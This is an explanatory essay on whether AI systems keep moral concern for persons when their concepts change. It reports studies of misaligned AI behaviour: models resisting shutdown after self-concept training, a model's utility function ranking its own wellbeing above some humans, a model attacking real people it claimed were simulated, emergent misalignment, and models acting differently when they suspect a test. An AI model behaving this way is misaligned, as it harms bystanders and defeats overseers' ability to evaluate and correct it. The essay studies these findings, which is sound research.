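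Whether an AI can carry over a concern for persons depends partly on whether "person" is more like "tree", which still refers to something in the new picture of the world, or more like "ghost", which doesn't. If someone defines a person as a body with a soul, the concept may be partly like both.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) presents a recent version of the translation problem. Lang and Forré treat a person's values as a weighted sum, in which the degree to which each feature is present in an outcome is multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The AI describes the same outcome in different features. If a linear map, one that only rescales features and adds them together, turns the AI's features into the person's, then the AI's features are sufficient to express those values. The mathematics resembles U∘φ, but Lang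 and Forré want to learn a person's values from feedback, while de Blanc wanted to preserve an agent's own.

An AI can fail to learn a value even when it has all the right features. In one of the paper's examples, a person rates four pieces of computer code without noticing that one contains a security flaw. The AI then can't tell from the ratings how much the person dislikes such flaws, and could even conclude that the person likes them. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that the person does notice removes the ambiguity, as long as the AI knows what the person believed about each piece. Similarly, an AI couldn't learn how much an animal's pain should count from the feedback of people who never notice that pain.

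### The case for optimism

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the conjecture that many different minds will find the same concepts useful because of how the world is organised. If this is true of the concept "person", an AI could change its theory of persons and keep the concept.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains the setting with Alice and Bob, who agree on the odds of anything they can observe but may think about it quite differently. Alice might think of some numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Alice wants a guarantee that her concept can be worked out from Bob's concepts, whatever they are.

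Take two separate parts of the world that both of them can observe. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice has her guarantee if her concept meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows the value of the concept, observing one part tells her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** She can work out the value of the concept from either part alone.

They call a concept that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is temperature. Alice can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any small region of it, and once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of a distant one.

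The proof assumes that Bob's concepts also explain everything that connects the two parts. Because of redundancy, Alice's concept is information that both parts share. Bob's concepts capture all the shared information, so they determine hers. The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use a complete description of one part as his concept, and if Alice can't work hers out from that part alone, she can't recover it from Bob's.

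The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and records for each batch whether heads or tails came up more often. The two results usually match, but not always. Anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

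Bob could also be a later scientist with a new theory. If the old theory predicted the two parts correctly, and the new theory explains the connection between them, a natural latent from the old theory will carry over to the new one. This helps explain why Yudkowsky's example seems so easy. Temperature meets the conditions about as well as anything, so a species that valued heat would have little trouble finding it again in the new theory.

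Persons meet the theorem's conditions less clearly. We can often recognise a person from a voice, a letter or a face alone, which is a kind of redundancy. But Descartes and Bentham could have agreed about everything a dog does and still disagreed about whether it suffers. If so, the dog's behaviour does not determine whether it suffers, and the theorem offers no guarantee for suffering as the basis of moral concern.

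An optimist could reply that suffering has several independent signs, such as those Jonathan Birch's team looked for in crabs and lobsters. If these signs usually appear together, suffering may come close to being a natural latent. That would be a good reason to expect an AI to have the concept, though not to expect it to care about suffering.

The theorem has other limits. Natural latents do not always exist. In a forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data falls far short of determining. According to the reply, the result may indeed fail if the two agents agree only approximately about what they will observe. This limit matters in an ontological crisis because scientists usually adopt a new theory when the old one has made wrong predictions. An online introduction to *Natural Latents* also announced a more general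 proof, then reported that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open.

In June 2026 Gretta Duleba complained in *A Test Suite for Concepts* that researchers in this area keep using gases, dogs and trees as examples, and very rarely consider concepts such as friendship or goodness. Duleba proposed a standard set of test cases that starts with balls and oranges and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

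Readers suggested harder cases. One reader proposed honesty, noting that we deceive ants with poisoned bait but would hardly call it dishonest, because we don't think of ants as beings we communicate with. A superintelligent AI might think of people the same way. Another reader pointed out that words such as "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement that the thing is bad, as "witch" did. An AI might find the pattern such a word refers to without sharing the judgement.

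### The case for worry

An AI could also lose its concern for persons while keeping the concept of a person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two dangers that seem to conflict. When an AI updates itself, its goals may take on new implications and drift away from human flourishing. But by default the AI will resist any change to its values, because the change would look like a loss when judged by its present values. Both could happen to the same system if it protected the wording of a goal while its idea of what the words covered gradually changed.

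In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes another way for values to change. The title refers to coming to see one's old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. With values, Ngo thinks simplicity trades off against *conservatism*, by which he means keeping the values one already has.

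Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may come to think that only welfare matters, and then start lying whenever it does more good. Someone who accepts Hidalgo's argument that persons are useful fictions may similarly stop valuing duties to particular people for their own sake.

Ngo worries that an AI might start with several fairly good values and simplify them into a bad one. For example, if it values appearing trustworthy and having emotional connections with people, it might come to value influence over people. The change might not happen until the AI is in an unfamiliar situation, in which case its earlier behaviour would give little warning. Similarly, a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

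The result need not be bad. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo also gives reasons to think AIs will simplify their values less than people do. Human brains have less space and data than artificial networks, so they need simple principles more. Developers may also prefer systems whose values change slowly, because these are more reliable.

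A commenter doubted that an agent would want to simplify its values. If it cares about three things and finds a single principle that generates them, it can use the principle as a shortcut, but it has no reason to stop caring about the three things. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Before Darwin, people had a confused idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms fit their environments, and Darwin's theory changed what they meant by fitness. A rule against lying is similarly vague, because it doesn't settle what counts as a lie.

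The commenter answered that understanding a machine does not change how one of its gears turns. Someone who wanted the gear to turn once a minute would still want that after learning what the gear was for.

Unlike "gear", "person" was unclear from the start, as the disputes about newborn babies and brain death show, so Ngo's reply applies best to the kind of concept that moral concern depends on. But vagueness is a reason to make a value more definite, not necessarily simpler. Another commenter suggested that someone whose rules conflict can add an exception for that case, much as chess players develop more detailed rules as they improve. An AI that revised its concept of a person this way would keep more of its old judgements than one that replaced them all with a single principle.

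## Tests of current AI models

An experimenter could test these theories on a language model by measuring how it treats people, changing its concept of a person through training or argument, and then measuring again. Nobody appears to have published such a study, though one may exist. In the closest experiment, researchers changed what models take "I" to mean and observed what the models then protected. Other researchers have measured whom models show concern for, or changed how models behave without trying to change their concepts. *CounterMoral* (2026) is about editing a model's moral judgements directly, not its concept of a person.

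### Changing what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, the experimenters taught each of the five accounts of "I" to five models, using 1,200 short dialogues about what counts as the same self and when that self ends. They removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so a model could learn that it ends when its weights no longer exist, but not that this would be bad.

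The experimenters then told each model that a maintainer planned to end something permanently, and asked whether it approved. Models rejected the plan more often when it would end what they had learned to call "I". They were also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. Before the training, models said yes less than 1 per cent of the time.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Rise in rejecting a plan to end it (percentage points) | Said that an identical copy was itself |
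|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 | 70% |
| The process now running | 52 | 0% |
| Its family of related models | 27 | 39% |
| Its goal | 8 | 80% |
| Its preferences | 24 | 83% |

The models mostly changed which plans they resisted, rather than becoming more resistant to change in general. In fourteen of the twenty combinations where the plan would end something the model did not identify with, the model rejected the plan less often than before.

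The models' attitude to their own shutdown also depended on the definition they had learned. Those that identified with their weights approved shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over the work, but only 18 per cent if an unrelated model would. Before the training, the figures were 47 and 58 per cent. After learning only a definition, these models came to act as if they accepted a view that Parfit had argued for at length, that it need not matter which of two continuers is really you.

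The paper cites an earlier study in which Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. The training changed the models' preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring.

So a change in a concept can redirect a model's protective behaviour without anyone teaching it a new value. But the models were protecting themselves, not other people, and they did so by choosing among labelled options in short written scenarios. They may have been answering as a character with that identity would in a story. A model's concept of a person may also be harder to change than its concept of itself, because people appear in almost all of its training text.

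The same method would work for the concept of a person. Experimenters could train models on statements that a person is a soul, a living body, a chain of psychological connections or a useful fiction, again without including any values. They could then ask the models about killing, promises, newborn babies and people with dementia. If the result for "I" also holds for "person", a model trained on the psychological account should object less to a death when a copy of the victim survives.

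### Whom models show concern for

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models could recognise statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, and whether they would rate such discrimination as morally wrong. On average, the models classified about 86 per cent of the statements correctly but rated far fewer as wrong. The highest share was 53.1 per cent, from a version of Meta's Llama. Across all the models, using animals for meat was rated wrong 28 per cent of the time and using them for fur 49 per cent of the time.

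Most people would lose more by giving up meat than by giving up fur, which may be why they condemn fur more readily. A language model would lose nothing in either case, but it has probably learned from human writing a set of verdicts shaped by what people would lose.

Reasoning models do not reliably show more concern for animals. DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned the treatment of animals somewhat more often than the company's ordinary chat model but was worse at recognising speciesist statements. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini classified only 47.2 per cent of the statements correctly and ranked sixteenth of the 17 models in how often it condemned them.

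In the same study, models that had to choose usually saved one human rather than several animals. This preference disappeared when the human and the animal were described as having equal mental capacities, and it tended to reverse when the animal was more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that models give weight to cognitive capacity rather than to species. That view would be closer to Locke's than to Bentham's, and would have the same difficulty with newborn babies.

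*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then calculated the utility function that best fitted each model's choices. The choices were consistent enough for the researchers to conclude that large models have coherent value systems of their own. The function for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. It also placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people.

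GPT-4o would presumably have said no if asked directly whether Americans matter less. The ratios come from many forced choices, most of which no user would ever put to a model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. This makes the ratios better evidence that a model can state a principle of equality without following it in its choices than of how today's models rank nationalities.

### Real people taken for simulations

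An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about a model's actions rather than its answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it had sincerely believed this, we could explain the attack as a mistake of fact, as Lewis explained the witch trials. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when the investigators asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

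The conclusion that the targets are simulated makes an attack look harmless, much as Descartes's theory excused killing animals. But the excuse does not fully explain the conduct in either case. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

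A model can keep the ordinary concept of a person and the rule against harming people, and still decide too easily that no real person is present. This is a more immediate danger than a new philosophical theory of persons.

### What training changes

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which someone has marked as better. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that models took on questions of value through both stages. Supervised fine-tuning largely fixed those positions, and preference optimisation with popular datasets barely moved them, perhaps because the two answers in each pair tend to express similar values. When the researchers built pairs that differed sharply in values, preference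 optimisation could override what the model had learned earlier.

So a model's values are fairly stable under ordinary training but not under training that targets them. They can also change under training that seems unrelated to values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws it did not mention. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes recommending that AIs enslave humans. This broad change did not appear when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

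Other teams have found the effect in models of many kinds and sizes, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as an open question. One clue is that the damage varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. The training therefore seems to draw on something already in the model.

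*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests what that might be. The experimenters identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity connected with the persona, or character, it presents. Harmful fine-tuning normally made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when the experimenters blocked those directions throughout training. Blocking the same number of random directions made almost no difference (27.5 per cent). Adding the persona directions to a model with no harmful training was enough to produce misaligned answers.

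If this explanation is right, a model's concern for people is part of a character, and training that changes the character also changes the concern. An argument that persons are useful fictions might then do little harm by itself, but it might do more if it led the model to take on the character of someone who uses such arguments to excuse cruelty. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Other evidence suggests that a model's conduct can change while its concept stays much the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The experimenters then steered the fine-tuned model with the direction that had represented honesty in the original model. Its honesty score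 rose to 74.6 or 79.4 per cent, depending on the method, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 20.8 or 24.2 per cent. The original direction would not have worked so well if the training had scrambled the model's representation of honesty.

Unlike an agent in an ontological crisis, this model seems to have kept its concept of honesty but become less honest. A model could likewise keep its concept of a person but lose some of its moral concern for persons, and a test of whether it still understood the word "person" would not detect the change.

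### Whether models share a concept of a person

The natural abstraction hypothesis would gain support if different models represented people in much the same way, but the available evidence is indirect. The 17 models in *Speciesism in AI* largely agreed with one another across companies, and *Utility Engineering* found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) argued that models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, increasingly represent the same things in similar ways. But its evidence is about things like pictures and captions, not minds or persons.

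Companies also train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on each other's outputs, so models could agree because of their shared training data. A better test would find one model's internal pattern for representing a being as suffering, then check whether a matching pattern in another model picks out the same beings. The hard cases would be crabs, newborn babies and patients on ventilators, because models that agree about healthy adults may still disagree about these.

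### What Anthropic and OpenAI write down

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models on these documents. Neither company's documents base concern for people on a definition of a person.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies on lists and reasons. Its list of things Claude should weigh, in no particular order, includes individual wellbeing, the protection of vulnerable groups, equal and fair treatment of all individuals, and the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings". These categories overlap, which may make them safer than a single definition. A model that came to doubt that persons exist would still have a reason not to hurt anything that can feel, just as an accused witch still had the protections of a neighbour. But if sentience were the only category to survive, someone under anaesthetic or in a coma might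 not be protected.

Anthropic also avoids defining words such as "good" and "ethical", and uses them to mean whatever they ordinarily mean. This leaves open the possibility that people have been wrong about what goodness is. Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions about ethics, but Anthropic wants it to keep a strong default of acting conventionally. If a conclusion conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, Claude should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Anthropic expects to revise the document and says that parts of it may come to look mistaken.

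OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. The previous version had a section called "Love humanity" under the heading of style. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the section's removal in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, arguing that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

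OpenAI wants its models to benefit humanity, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. The new Spec therefore gives a model's own moral conclusions little authority. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the two versions in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, explains that a model must treat its judgement as fallible even when it is certain, and must not let it override the legitimate decisions of the people in charge. It may raise disagreements through proper channels. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what a future society should choose.

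Anthropic tries to give its model moral concern of its own and to limit how it acts on unusual conclusions, while OpenAI relies more on its model deferring to people. Neither approach avoids the problem of a changing concept. A deferential model still has to recognise the people in charge, and if its concept of a person has changed, it might misidentify them. Anthropic's limits depend on the model still recognising a killing as murder.

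Anthropic and OpenAI both think it helps to give models reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand "why we want them to behave in certain ways". OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has promised to share results later and acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

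The comparison in Betley's experiment is some evidence that this could work, since a legitimate reason for the insecure code changed what the model learned from it. But that was a reason for a particular request. It is not known whether a model that has learned why killing is wrong would keep the prohibition after rejecting part of the explanation. Teaching reasons could make a concern more fragile if they depend on a theory of persons that the model later gives up.

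### When a model suspects a test

Models often suspect they are being tested, which will complicate the missing experiment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one of them, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

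A model that considers whether it is being tested sometimes acts differently as a result. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

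In a test of concern, a model may treat people better than it otherwise would if it thinks it is being graded, or worse if it thinks the people are imaginary, as Mythos 5 perhaps did. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and under the new Model Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even in an apparent simulation. Models may not always follow these instructions.

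Comparing two versions of the same model would be less vulnerable to this problem than relying on a single score. Suppose one version had learned a new concept of a person and the other had not. If both suspected a test equally often, their suspicion would be less likely to explain a difference in how they treated people. The experimenters would have to check that the suspicion was equal, because a model just trained on 1,200 dialogues about what persons are might well guess why someone is asking it about them.
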